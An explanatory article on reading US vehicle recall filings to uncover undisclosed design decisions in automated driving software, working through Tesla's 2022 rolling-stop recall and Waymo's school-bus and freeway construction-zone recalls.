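# Compulsory defect filings as a way to discover undisclosed AI design decisions

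## What compulsory filings are, and what counts as an undisclosed design decision

Compulsory defect filings are reports that a manufacturer must give a public authority when one of its products turns out to be unsafe. American carmakers have filed them for decades, mostly about physical parts such as airbags and brakes. Software now does some or all of the driving in many cars, so some reports concern how it steers, brakes or responds to a stop sign. A few describe behaviour that the manufacturer had chosen but not fully explained to the public.

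How does anyone outside a company learn that it built an AI system to behave in a certain way? Watching the system reveals what it did, but not whether anybody meant it to. Voluntary disclosure, meaning what a company publishes by its own choice (release notes, blog posts, safety reports, model documentation), contains whatever the company cared to put in. Leaks and lawsuits bring out more, though nobody can count on them. A compulsory filing is a record that a company must give a public body by law, on pain of penalty, and here someone other than the company sets the questions. They may not be the questions an outsider would ask. The purposes listed in NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), the American regulation on vehicle defects, are to get owners notified and unsafe vehicles repaired, and to keep the regulator informed. Exposing engineering choices is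 not among them. (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator.)

### Design decisions, learned behaviour and malfunctions

A design decision is a developer's choice about how a system should behave, including its thresholds, priorities, sensors and warnings. Learned behaviour is behaviour that training produced and nobody specified. A malfunction is a system's failure to do what its maker intended.

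Suppose a delivery robot crosses a street while the signal is red. This could be a design decision, learned behaviour or a malfunction, and a passer-by's video would look the same in each case. It is a design decision if an engineer wrote a rule that lets the robot cross on red when its sensors detect no vehicle within 40 metres, because waiting at every signal made deliveries late. It is learned behaviour if nobody wrote such a rule, but the company trained the robot on recordings of pedestrians, many of whom crossed on red, and the robot came to do the same. It is a malfunction if the makers meant the robot to stop, but low sun washed out the camera image and the software classed the red signal as green.

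Training makes these distinctions less clear. Suppose testers find before launch that the trained robot crosses on red at 3 in every 100 crossings, and a manager reads the figure and approves the launch anyway. Crossing on red is still learned behaviour, because nobody specified it, but the manager decided to accept it on public streets and in effect set a threshold of 3 in 100. Decisions can also contribute to a malfunction. Low sun may blind the camera, but someone chose to fit one camera and no second sensor, and someone chose how confident the software must be before it treats a signal as green.

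It seems sensible to count a fault as a decision only if the company knew about it. Without that limit, this reasoning would turn every fault into a decision, since somebody released every product that ever failed, and the category would be useless. A company that releases a system while knowing of a behaviour, or keeps it running after finding out, has decided to accept that behaviour. If the company never found the behaviour, it decided, at most, how hard to look. It therefore matters a lot when the testers saw the crossings and when the robots went out.

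Real cars have shown both kinds of behaviour. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an essay by a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, describes self-driving cars as "designed to stop cold" when they can no longer resolve uncertainty. Engineers intended this as a safety feature, even though the stopped cars sometimes blocked roads and kept out emergency vehicles. In phantom braking, by contrast, a car brakes hard for no obvious reason, and nobody had explained why when the essay appeared. In May 2022 NHTSA told Tesla that it had received 758 complaints about phantom braking in Model 3 and Model Y cars. The essay gives a general account in which a driving system guesses what is in front of it from the labelled images it was trained on. No collection of images covers every situation, so a car may behave differently on the same stretch of road as the sun moves. If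 this explains phantom braking, then the braking is both learned behaviour, because it came from training, and a malfunction, because it defeats what the makers wanted.

When a self-driving car stops by design, onlookers can mistake the stop for a breakdown. In February 2023, a Waymo robotaxi held up traffic in San Francisco because its back door was not completely closed. Someone at Waymo had probably decided that a car with an open door should not drive.

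### Degrees of non-disclosure

A company may keep all or part of a design decision to itself. When it keeps all of it, nobody outside the company knows about the behaviour. For example, the robots might cross on red only late at night, on empty streets, without anyone outside the company noticing.

People often know what a system does but not under what conditions. For example, residents might post videos of robots crossing on red without knowing that the rule depends on a clear distance of 40 metres, so they couldn't argue about whether 40 metres is enough. Tesla's rolling-stop feature, which let cars pass some stop signs without halting, was a similar case until a 2022 recall report set out when it operated.

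A company may also publish both the behaviour and its conditions and hold back only its reasons, such as which alternatives it tested, how large it thought the risk was and what it stood to gain. Tesla's robotaxi, the Cybercab, visibly has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, but Tesla's grounds for treating such a car as lawful are harder to see. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains that manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, subject to the regulator's oversight. Tesla certified the Cybercab and put a small number into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. The regulator opened an investigation the same day, which is not a finding against the company. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the investigation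 will examine the process and technical data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards do not apply to such a vehicle.

The reasons for a design decision are worth knowing even when the behaviour is public. A city council would want to treat a 40-metre threshold differently depending on whether it came from braking tests or a delivery-time target.

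### How US vehicle law produces the record

Car manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, so no official approves the design of an ordinary car before it goes on sale. Manufacturers have usually not had to justify their design choices to the government by then, and much of the explaining starts when something goes wrong. The filing duties come from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, now chapter 301 of Title 49 of the United States Code.

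The central filing requirement is in section 30118(c), and Part 573 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations gives the details. Once a manufacturer has determined that a defect is related to safety, it has five working days to send NHTSA a recall report. According to NHTSA, section 573.6 requires the first version to name the manufacturer, identify the vehicles, explain how they differ from similar vehicles outside the recall, and describe the defect and the risk. The manufacturer may send other information later, within five working days of confirming it, including the number of vehicles, the estimated percentage that have the defect, the remedy, and a chronology of the main events that led to the determination.

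That list does not require a company to say whether it chose the behaviour, so a reader has to infer this, mainly from the description and the chronology. The five days run from the company's determination, not from the day an engineer first saw the behaviour. A manufacturer that considers its own design decision safe has made no such determination, so it does not have to file a report unless the regulator determines otherwise.

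"Defect" has a broader meaning in law than in ordinary speech. The Act's definition includes "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material", and NHTSA (2016) noted in its guidance on automated safety technologies that this covers defects in design. The guidance also treats software and later updates to it as motor vehicle equipment. A record of more than a trivial number of failures in normal operation can be enough for the agency to find a defect, even without an engineering explanation. If the agency knows the root cause of a software hazard, a defect exists even if nothing has yet failed on the road. For a recall, the defect must also pose an unreasonable risk to safety, which depends on the likelihood and severity of future harm.

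One example in the agency's non-binding guidance resembles the delivery robot case. A manufacturer fits an electronic gearshift without the notches that let a driver feel which gear is engaged, and drivers may get out believing that the car is in park. Every part works as its designers intended, but the design may still present an unreasonable risk if it does not guard against that foreseeable mistake, for instance by immobilising the car when the driver's door opens. The agency applied the same reasoning to driving systems that let a person give up control but do not allow enough for the driver being inattentive when they have to take it back. A deliberate choice can therefore be a defect, which is why recall reports are worth searching for design decisions. The reports are also ambiguous, because a manufacturer files the same kind of report for a chosen behaviour as for a broken wire.

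NHTSA can demand information without waiting for a report. Section 30166 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code allows the Secretary of Transportation, who delegates the work to NHTSA, to order any person to answer specific questions, under oath if necessary, and to subpoena witnesses and records. A court can punish disobedience as contempt. An information request is a letter in which NHTSA orders a manufacturer to answer questions and hand over documents. The agency can use it to ask whether the company intended the behaviour, which the recall report leaves open.

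The same section also requires manufacturers to give the department copies of what they tell dealers and owners about a defect, which the department must post online. Manufacturers must also submit early-warning data, such as claims for deaths and serious injuries, which is not made public unless the Secretary determines that releasing it will help carry out the recall provisions. Companies must separately report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance under the Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, which NHTSA (2026) moved to renew for three years in a streamlined form. More generally, section 30167 (U.S. Code, *Disclosure of information by the Secretary of Transportation*) directs the Secretary to disclose defect information that will assist with recalls, subject to protections for trade secrets and other confidential information.

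The maximum total fine for breaking the recall-reporting rules is about a hundred times the one aimed specifically at knowingly false or misleading reports. eCFR's *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49* (2026) lists the amounts in force on August 6, 2026. A manufacturer that breaks the recall-reporting rules owes up to $27,874 per violation. Each vehicle counts as a separate violation, up to $139,356,994 for a related series, a limit reached at about 5,000 vehicles. Refusing to answer the regulator carries a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with the same limit for a related series. The fine for knowingly false or misleading reports is at most $6,823 a day and $1,364,624 in all. It covers only information that the person had first certified as accurate, under a process that section 30166(o) required the Secretary to create for answers given in investigations.

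The heavier penalty is up to 15 years in prison, under section 30170 of the U.S. Code. It applies to a person who falsifies or withholds required information, but only if they specifically intended to mislead the Secretary about a safety defect that had caused death or serious injury. The provision does not cover a misleading account of a design decision that has not yet hurt anyone.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) puts the average at 976 recall reports a year from about 240 manufacturers, and estimates that a major carmaker spends 40 hours preparing each one. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) counts 997 recalls for 2025. Companies started most of these on their own. The agency classes only 123 as recalls that it influenced, but they include many of the largest and covered about half of the vehicles and other items affected (15.8 million of 31.3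 million). Very few recalls concern fully automated driving. The agency's chart of such recalls from 2022 to 2025 lists only four companies, Cruise, Pony.ai, Waymo and Zoox.

### Three families of record

Vehicle filings are the oldest and most detailed records of this kind, but a company that builds AI may also have to file reports with securities regulators and, more recently, with authorities that oversee AI.

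| Family | Who files | What triggers a filing | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle safety | Makers of vehicles and vehicle equipment, to NHTSA | A safety defect, a question from the regulator, or certain crashes | Anyone, apart from material that the regulator keeps confidential |
| Securities | Companies with publicly traded shares, to the US Securities and Exchange Commission | The calendar (annual and quarterly reports), and events that matter to investors | Anyone, apart from passages that the company may lawfully redact |
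| AI reporting | Developers covered by laws such as California's SB 53 or the EU AI Act, to a state or European authority | A serious incident | Mainly the authority that receives it |

Making a design decision is not one of the triggers in the third column. Companies file because of danger, money or an incident, and they reveal the decision only if they cannot explain the event without it. If the company behind the delivery robot also sold shares to the public, it might tell investors about a city's ban on its robots without mentioning the 40 metres.

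### Four tests for a filing

Four questions help in judging what any of these records is worth to someone looking for an undisclosed design decision:

1. Did the company state the choice in the record, or must the reader infer it?
2. Does the record add to what was already public?
3. Can outsiders read it?
4. Did it arrive in time to matter?

"The robot may enter a crossing against the signal" could describe a malfunction, so it is weaker evidence of a design decision than "the software permits crossing on red when no vehicle is within 40 metres". Whether the decision counts as undisclosed depends on how much was already public. A filing that confirms what residents have already filmed adds little unless it gives the conditions or the reasons, though a company's confirmation under legal duty settles arguments that videos cannot.

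The third does not depend on the developer's candour. A developer may give a regulator a full and honest account of a design decision that the regulator then does not publish. The regulator may act on the account, but the public learns nothing new.

Timing is the hardest to judge, because it depends on who needs the information and for what. Someone deciding whether to ride in a car needs it before the ride, while a legislator or a court can use it years later. The five-working-day deadline starts only when the company determines that there is a defect, which may take a long time. A manufacturer can also use an over-the-air update, a software change delivered remotely, to remove a behaviour before most owners have heard of the recall. The public then first reads about the design decision when it no longer affects how the cars behave.

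## How to read a recall report: Tesla's rolling-stop feature

Tesla filed its recall report on the rolling-stop feature on January 27, 2022. The press began covering it on February 1, and by February 3 an over-the-air update was removing the feature. Tesla planned to mail recall letters to owners on March 28. The feature was part of "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), software that requires a driver's supervision. Tesla was then beta-testing FSD with selected customers.

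NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) is a four-page form that Tesla filled in. Some of its fields come from section 573.6 of the regulation, and others come only from the agency's template, which section 573.9 requires manufacturers to use (the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in February 2026). The template has a field for the cause of the defect, and an older guide to it, NHTSA's *Safety Defect and Noncompliance Report Guide for Equipment*, also includes questions about warnings and about how the remedy differs from the recalled part. The questions about the cause and the remedy's differences are the most useful for finding a design decision, but neither is in the regulation's list.

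### Population and percentage

NHTSA requires a manufacturer to explain how it selected the vehicles for a recall. For a bad batch of parts, the answer is often a range of build dates. Tesla selected cars that had FSD Beta and ran firmware (the software installed in the vehicle) numbered 2020.40.4.10 or later. It also gave build dates, from September 9, 2016 to December 30, 2021 across four models, but these don't show when the feature was introduced, because it arrived four years after the earliest date.

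Tesla counted 53,822 vehicles and estimated that 100% of them had the defect. Manufacturers must report this percentage because they often have to recall many sound vehicles to catch a few faulty ones. A figure of 100% is only a hint that the behaviour was chosen, since a design decision and a bug could equally be present in every copy of the software. The feature also had to be enabled in the driver's settings, and Tesla did not report how many cars had it enabled or how often those cars rolled through a junction.

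### Defect and cause

In the defect field, Tesla described a "software functionality" that let a car travel at up to 5.6 mph through intersections with stop signs on every approach, without first coming to a complete stop. It said that entering such an intersection without stopping "may increase the risk of collision". Tesla cited no violation of a federal safety standard, so this risk was the only basis for the recall.

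"Allows" could still describe an oversight. In the cause field, Tesla wrote that the feature "is designed to allow" the car through without a complete stop, and listed seven conditions:

1. The FSD Beta profile settings have the feature enabled.
2. The car is approaching an all-way stop.
3. The car is travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. The car detects no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. The car detects no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection.
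6. Visibility is sufficient as the car approaches.
7. Every road entering the intersection has a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car would stop completely. These conditions are the real counterpart of the delivery robot's 40 metres, and they let an outsider argue about specifics, such as whether 30 mph is too fast for the crossing road. Tesla did not explain the 5.6 mph figure, but it equals 2.5 metres per second, so an engineer probably picked a round metric number.

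Other parts of the list are vaguer. Tesla did not define "relevant", "near" or "sufficient visibility", so outsiders could not tell how close a cyclist had to be for the car to stop. Stumpf (2022) pointed out in *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs* that the conditions also assume the car correctly recognises the type of junction, the speed limits and everyone nearby. If the car failed to detect a cyclist, that malfunction would trigger the deliberate rolling stop in a situation Tesla had meant to exclude.

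The form also asks about any warning that can occur. Tesla answered "None".

### Chronology

The chronology must include a summary of warranty claims and field reports, with the dates they arrived. Tesla's has four entries. On October 20, 2020, a firmware release introduced the feature to a limited group of early users. On January 10 and 19, 2022, Tesla met with NHTSA to discuss the feature and its "operating parameters". On January 20, Tesla decided on a recall. As of January 27, it knew of no warranty claims, field reports, crashes, injuries or deaths related to the feature.

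Tesla released the feature on October 20, 2020, and filed the report 464 days later, on January 27, 2022. It listed no event between the release and its first meeting with NHTSA, 447 days after the release. Tesla still met the legal deadline because it filed on the fifth working day after its determination.

Most of the recalled cars had the feature for about four months at most, much less than 464 days. The number of FSD Beta vehicles in the United States grew from a few thousand at the end of September 2021 to nearly 60,000 in January 2022, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal. But 464 days is the right measure of how long disclosure took, because Tesla's rule was in use on public roads for all that time before the company filed an account of it.

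Tesla wrote that it had made the determination "voluntarily". Its recall web page, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, describes the recall as proactive, and the copy of NHTSA's database entry in Justia's *TESLA MODEL X 2022* (2022) lists the manufacturer as the initiator. Yet in Tesla's own chronology, the second meeting came one day before the decision, and Fortune (2022) reported that the company agreed to disable the feature after questions from NHTSA. "Voluntary" seems to mean only that the agency had not ordered the recall, so the sequence of events is better evidence of what prompted it.

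### Remedy

Tesla would disable the feature with firmware release 2021.44.30.15, starting in early February. The template includes a question about how the remedy differs from the recalled version, and Tesla answered that the new releases "disable the 'rolling stop' functionality".

If the cars had been rolling through stop signs by mistake, the remedy would probably have made them recognise the signs better or brake sooner. Tesla instead removed a function that worked as intended. A company may also remove a feature because it is broken, so the remedy supports the cause field but would prove little without it. The remedy did not end incomplete stops, which were among the reasons for a much larger FSD recall that Fortune (2023) reported a year later.

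The form also has a field for when the manufacturer corrected the problem in production. Tesla wrote that this did not apply, because it had never installed these releases on new vehicles at the factory. Every affected car therefore got the behaviour after it was built.

### What the public already knew

Tesla had already named the feature in public three months before the recall report, but the report revealed the feature's top speed, its start date and most of its conditions.

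In the notes for the first FSD Beta, reproduced in Teslascope's *Release Notes*, Tesla told drivers that the car would change lanes, choose forks in the road, steer around vehicles and objects, and make turns, but did not list rolling stops. Tesla North's *Tesla 2020.40.8.10 Software Update* (2020), dated October 21, confirms the release date, although it gives a slightly different firmware number from the one Tesla later filed.

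The first public sign of the feature came from a hacker known as "green", who got into the software's developer settings and found an option called "California Stop", a common term for rolling through a stop sign. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving settings leak reveals myriad of options* treated it as one of the funny options. Slashdot's *Tesla Full Self-Driving System's Beta Developer Settings Leaked* (December 9, 2020) listed it among the FSD defaults. Electrek also noted that Tesla had not yet activated everything in the menu, so readers could not be sure that customers' cars were rolling through stop signs.

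Tesla itself named the feature in October 2021, when its release notes for FSD Beta 10.3 announced profiles that let drivers control "behaviours like rolling stops". Tesla North's *Tesla 2021.36.5.2 Software Update* (2021) copied the notes on October 23, and Not Tesla App's *FSD v10.3 Release Notes* has nearly the same text. On January 9, 2022, The Verge's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' beta has an 'assertive' driving mode* (2022) described the settings screen from an image and a video. The screen listed three profiles, Chill, Average and Assertive, with descriptions stating that a car in either of the last two "may perform rolling stops". The Verge was still not sure whether this meant that cars would fail to stop fully at stop signs.

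Tesla's first listed meeting with NHTSA took place the next day. Stumpf noted that Twitter users had been alerting NHTSA, and Claims Journal also traced the agency's questions to attention on social media. Outsiders' observations therefore helped produce the filing, which then revealed details they could not have seen.

| | Public before January 27, 2022 | Added by the recall report |
|---|---|---|
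| Behaviour | Cars "may perform rolling stops" in two profiles | The feature works only at all-way stops |
| Traffic and visibility | Nothing specific | No relevant road users detected nearby, and sufficient visibility |
| Speed of the car | Nothing specific | Up to 5.6 mph |
| Speed limit of the roads | Nothing specific | 30 mph or less |
| Start date | October 2021, with a hint in the leak of December 2020 | October 20, 2020 |
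| Reasons for the choice | None | None |

Several readers of the report got the feature's start date wrong or left it incomplete. Stumpf, citing the report, wrote that the feature began in October 2021, and Claims Journal printed "Oct. 20" without a year. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Ed Markey also dated the feature to the October 2021 update in their letter of February 8 (U.S. Senate, 2022). Tesla's chronology dates the start to October 2020, and the leaked developer menu supports that date.

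The filing still leaves unclear how the feature worked in its first year. The first condition on Tesla's list refers to the profile settings, which Tesla added only in October 2021, so the list must describe the later form of the feature. Tesla gave no history of the thresholds, and the cars of late 2020 may have followed different ones.

Tesla put the conditions in its release notes only after the filing. *Tesla FSD Beta 10.10 Release Notes Confirm "Rolling Stop" Removal* (Mihalascu, 2022) reproduced them on February 3. They differ from the report in one detail: the release notes give speed limits "below 30 mph", but Tesla filed "30 mph or less". This difference matters because many American streets have a limit of exactly 30 mph. The filed wording is safer to rely on because Tesla gave it to a regulator under a legal duty.

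The report does not explain why Tesla wanted the feature. The senators asked when Tesla had first considered rolling stops, why, what alternatives it had weighed and who had given final approval. They also asked whether any Tesla feature failed to follow traffic laws. In a later letter (U.S. Senate, 2023), senators complained that Tesla's reply had not answered the traffic-law question, and quoted a passage in which the company described its "comprehensive safety validation review" in general terms.

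### The dispute over safety

Tesla had disbanded its media relations department, as Tom Krisher of the Associated Press noted, so its chief executive, Elon Musk, defended the feature publicly on Twitter. On February 1 he wrote that "there were no safety issues" and that the car "simply slowed to ~2 mph" and continued if the view was clear and there were no cars or pedestrians. The Next Web printed his post below one from a supporter, who insisted that the behaviour was "by design! not a mistake".

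Five days earlier, Tesla had filed a maximum speed of 5.6 mph, nearly three times Musk's figure of 2 mph. A car moves at a slow walking pace at 2 mph and at a jogging pace at 5.6 mph. Both figures could be accurate, since the filed range started at 0.1 mph and Musk may have had a typical stop in mind. But Tesla published no record of actual speeds, and it had decided to permit speeds up to 5.6 mph.

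NHTSA responded to the wider defence in an email quoted in Fierce Electronics' *Tesla's rolling stop leads to 53k vehicle recall and controversy*. The agency wrote that federal law prohibits selling vehicles with defects that pose unreasonable risks to safety, "including intentional design choices that are unsafe". On that view, the feature could be a defect even though it worked as intended.

The lack of known crashes is weak evidence that the risk was small, because most of the cars had the feature only briefly and a driver was supposed to be supervising each one. NHTSA gave no estimate of the risk in its statement either. Brad Templeton, in 4brad's *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype*, called the recall a surprisingly bold use of regulatory power and "probably a terrible idea". Jack Gold, an analyst quoted by Fierce Electronics, saw no justification for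 a feature that breaks traffic law in many places, even if human drivers do the same.

Tesla's formal position differed from what Musk, its chief executive, chose to tell the public. In *Important Safety Recall*, the letter it was required by law to send to owners, Tesla said it had decided that a safety-related defect existed. The letter does not prove that the feature was dangerous, because a company may concede a defect to avoid a fight with its regulator.

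### How to find the letters for the same recall

Each recall has a number. In 22V-037, "22" is the year and "V" stands for vehicle. Searching for the number on NHTSA's recalls page brings up the recall's other documents. Some databases drop the hyphen and add three zeros, giving 22V037000.

The file names start with a prefix for the document type, followed by the recall number and a few unpredictable digits. The recall report, for instance, is RCLRPT-22V037-4462.

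| Prefix | Document |
|---|---|
| RCLRPT | The manufacturer's recall report |
| RCAK | NHTSA's letter acknowledging the report |
| RCONL | The manufacturer's letter to owners |
| RCRIT | Repair instructions for service centres |
| RCLQRT | Quarterly reports on repairs |
| RCLYLY | Annual reports on repairs |

NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), is misleading, although such letters usually give the quickest summary. Its title makes the feature sound like a malfunction, and its summary mentions the "rolling stop" functionality without giving the conditions or using the word "designed". Anyone who searched recall titles for deliberate choices would probably have missed this one.

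The owner letter includes the 5.6 mph figure but mentions only "certain conditions", so owners who relied on it learned less than anyone who read the recall report. Manufacturers must send NHTSA a draft of the letter before mailing it. Tesla's draft is a template with blanks for the owner's name and address.

The repair instructions can fill in technical details. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware To Remove Rolling Stop Functionality From Full Self-Driving (Beta)* (2022), a service bulletin dated March 2, identifies the last affected release as 2021.44.30.14, while the recall report gives only the first. The progress reports mostly count repairs, so they rarely help with design decisions. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 22V-233* (2025), on a Tesla airbag recall, shows 6,215 of 7,289 cars remedied by the end of 2024, and NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 22V798* (2025) gives the same kind of figures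 for a seat-belt recall.

### A procedure for any recall report

1. **Read the cause field first.** Phrases such as "designed to" or "intended to" point to a choice, and so do operating conditions and numerical thresholds. A coding error or a bad weld points to a malfunction. Do not rely on the title or the agency's summary.
2. **Read the chronology.** Find the date when the behaviour first reached vehicles, including the year, and count the days to the filing. Note any long gap, and whether the company met the regulator before it made its decision.
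3. **Check how the remedy differs from the recalled version.** If the company removed a function, changed a threshold or added a warning, somebody had probably chosen the earlier arrangement. If it made the product do what it was always supposed to do, a malfunction is more likely.
4. **Compare dated public statements.** Collect release notes, settings screens, owner's manuals, executives' posts and news reports, as well as securities filings if the company has public shareholders. Sort them into those from before the filing and those from after it. Tesla's release notes of February 3, 2022 contain nearly all the conditions, and without the date they would look like evidence that the company had disclosed them all along.

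## How to tell a choice from a malfunction in robotaxi recalls

Tesla's rolling-stop recall is easy to classify as a choice because Tesla wrote in the cause field that it had designed the cars to behave that way. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, left the cause field empty in its recalls over school buses, freeway construction zones and flooded roads. A reader has to infer from the defect description, the chronology and the remedy whether Waymo chose what its cars did.

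The wording of those fields offers three grades of evidence. The table shows how the maker of the delivery robot might write each one.

| Grade | What the company writes | What the robot's maker might write |
|---|---|---|
| Stated design | It designed the system to do something that led to the behaviour | "We designed the robot to cross on red when no vehicle is within 40 metres" |
| Stated priority | The software ranked one goal above another | "The robot put arriving on time above waiting for the signal" |
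| Outcome only | What happened, without a reason | "The robot may enter a crossing against the signal" |

The grades rank how much a company has admitted. A company may admit very little about a deliberate choice, so a low grade does not show that the behaviour was a malfunction.

### The school-bus recall: stated design

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm (a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus), and wait until the bus driver turns off the lights and folds the arm back. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, Waymo reported that its cars sometimes stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on too early.

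Waymo explained why in the defect description. It had designed its driving software with "features that avoid impeding progress of priority vehicles", and counted school buses and public buses as priority vehicles. While a car was giving way to a school bus, the software could determine that the car might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would then drive on to get out of the way.

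These features predated the problem. According to Waymo, cars began passing stopped buses only with the software release of August 20, 2025, which it deployed broadly in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users are about to do. Afterward, the software sometimes classified the car as holding up a bus that was stopped with its stop arm out.

Keeping out of the way of buses was therefore a design decision, and driving past a stopped school bus was a malfunction that resulted from it. Waymo wrote that the cars had proceeded "when it was not appropriate to do so". Quoting only "Waymo has designed" would suggest that the company meant its cars to pass stopped school buses, which the report does not support. It is important to check what "designed" applies to, because Tesla had used it for the behaviour that NHTSA objected to, while Waymo used it for a feature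 that led to the malfunction.

In the remedy field, Waymo wrote that the new software no longer puts getting out of another vehicle's way ahead of "appropriately remaining stationary" when a school bus is signalling the car to stop. The old software therefore prioritized moving once it determined that the car was in the way, which the defect description only implies. This presumably hadn't mattered under the earlier prediction method, because the software did not then treat a car waiting at a stopped bus as being in the way. Waymo did not explain whether anyone had considered which goal should take priority. An engineer may have put them in the wrong order, or nobody may have thought of the case.

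It is clearer when Waymo knew. The chronology contains these dates:

- On September 22, 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo later identified this as the first known case.
- In October, engineers looking into a rising rate of such events found the behaviour and wrote a software change.
- On October 30, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out the change as a hotfix, meaning an urgent update outside the normal release schedule.
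- Between November 5 and 17, Waymo installed the hotfix on all the affected cars.
- On December 2, its Safety Board reviewed the matter, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall.

Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour, dated September 25 to November 14, and of no collisions. It gave no figures from its comparison with human drivers.

The first cars received the hotfix 6 days after the committee's decision, and the last received it 18 days after. Waymo listed no restriction on driving near schools during that time, so it had decided to tolerate the malfunction for those weeks. That may have been reasonable if the risk was small. But at least one citation came during the rollout, and Waymo did not break the 12 citations down by date.

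The recall report became public after Waymo had changed the cars. Waymo owns the whole fleet, so it had no outside owners to notify by letter, as Tesla did. Passengers and parents had to rely on the recall report or news coverage.

### What Waymo told the public about the buses

NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, 2025, after a media report about an event in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car with no human safety operator on board that stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus near students getting off, and went past the extended stop arm.

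Waymo said at the time that the car had approached from an angle at which the flashing lights and stop sign "were not visible" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025), implying that the car could not detect them. Waymo's recall report seven weeks later described cars that gave way to a school bus and then decided to move.

The two accounts do not necessarily conflict. The Atlanta event and the first case in Waymo's chronology both took place on September 22, but they may not be the same event. Waymo did not name the city, and it wrote that its car had slowed to 5 mph, while NHTSA wrote that the Atlanta car had initially stopped. If the events were separate, the Atlanta car may have had a different problem that the recall report does not explain. If they were the same, Waymo's first public explanation left out the part that the company could have changed by design.

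On December 5, Waymo announced it would file a recall. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company had identified a "software issue" that contributed to its cars illegally passing school buses, and believed they now did better than human drivers in these situations. It also declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better". Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) also includes this statement.

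Neither article mentions priority vehicles, although Waymo's engineers had found the behaviour in October. The public seems to have learned about the feature from the recall report Waymo filed a few days later. "A software issue" was accurate, but most readers would have imagined an ordinary bug.

### Whether the school-bus fix worked

Axios reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA that five incidents had happened in November 2025, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update, but that delay cannot explain the incidents in 2026. The district had documented 19 violations by early December 2025, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* put the total at 24 by mid-January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating one from January 12,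 2026, along with similar incidents in Austin.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, an investigation into whether a recall worked, which covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency will assess whether Waymo's remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix.

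It is hard to tell how many incidents that means. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a small news site's article quoting NHTSA's opening document, reports that the agency found "a large number of reported incidents" but marked the total as confidential. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. But citations undercount the behaviour, since the first case in Waymo's chronology did not lead to one.

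The query bears on how to classify the original behaviour, though it does not establish that the fix failed. If the hotfix did stop cars from putting the bus's progress first, the later incidents had other causes, and Waymo's December 2025 explanation covered only part of the problem. If it did not, the ranking was harder to remove than a simple written rule should be.

Human error can also cause a violation. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, describes one in which a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, misidentified a school bus while assisting a car. That would be neither a design decision about the driving software nor a malfunction in it. Wilson's article calls for some caution because it reports that all 19 Austin violations happened after the update, while Axios had reported that only five did.

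### The freeway recall: stated priority

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons. The car was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", "and/or" it had failed to recognise the construction zone.

The first reason describes a ranking of goals, but Waymo did not say that anyone designed the car to rank them this way. The word "inappropriately" suggests that the company disowned the ranking after seeing the results. The second reason describes a plain malfunction. Waymo joined the two with "and/or", which avoided committing to either.

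The chronology separates them a little. It lists 13 events:

| Date (2026) | Place | Events | Waymo's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 | Phoenix | 1 | The car did not recognise ramp closure signs |
| April 19 | Phoenix | 5 | The cars did not recognise ramp closure signs |
| May 18 | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Wrong priority, failure to recognise the zone, or both |

The six Phoenix events look like failures of recognition. Only the seven in the Bay Area, where cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane, may have involved the ranking. Waymo did not report how many of those the ranking caused. There were probably more than 13 events in total, because Waymo wrote that its committee had considered "these and other events".

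Waymo also never identified the "other freeway hazards". Many people would approve of a car moving into a coned-off lane to avoid a lorry stopped directly ahead, but not to keep a little more distance from slow traffic. Without knowing what the hazards were, outsiders cannot judge whether the ranking was a sensible rule that went wrong in rare cases or a poor rule from the start.

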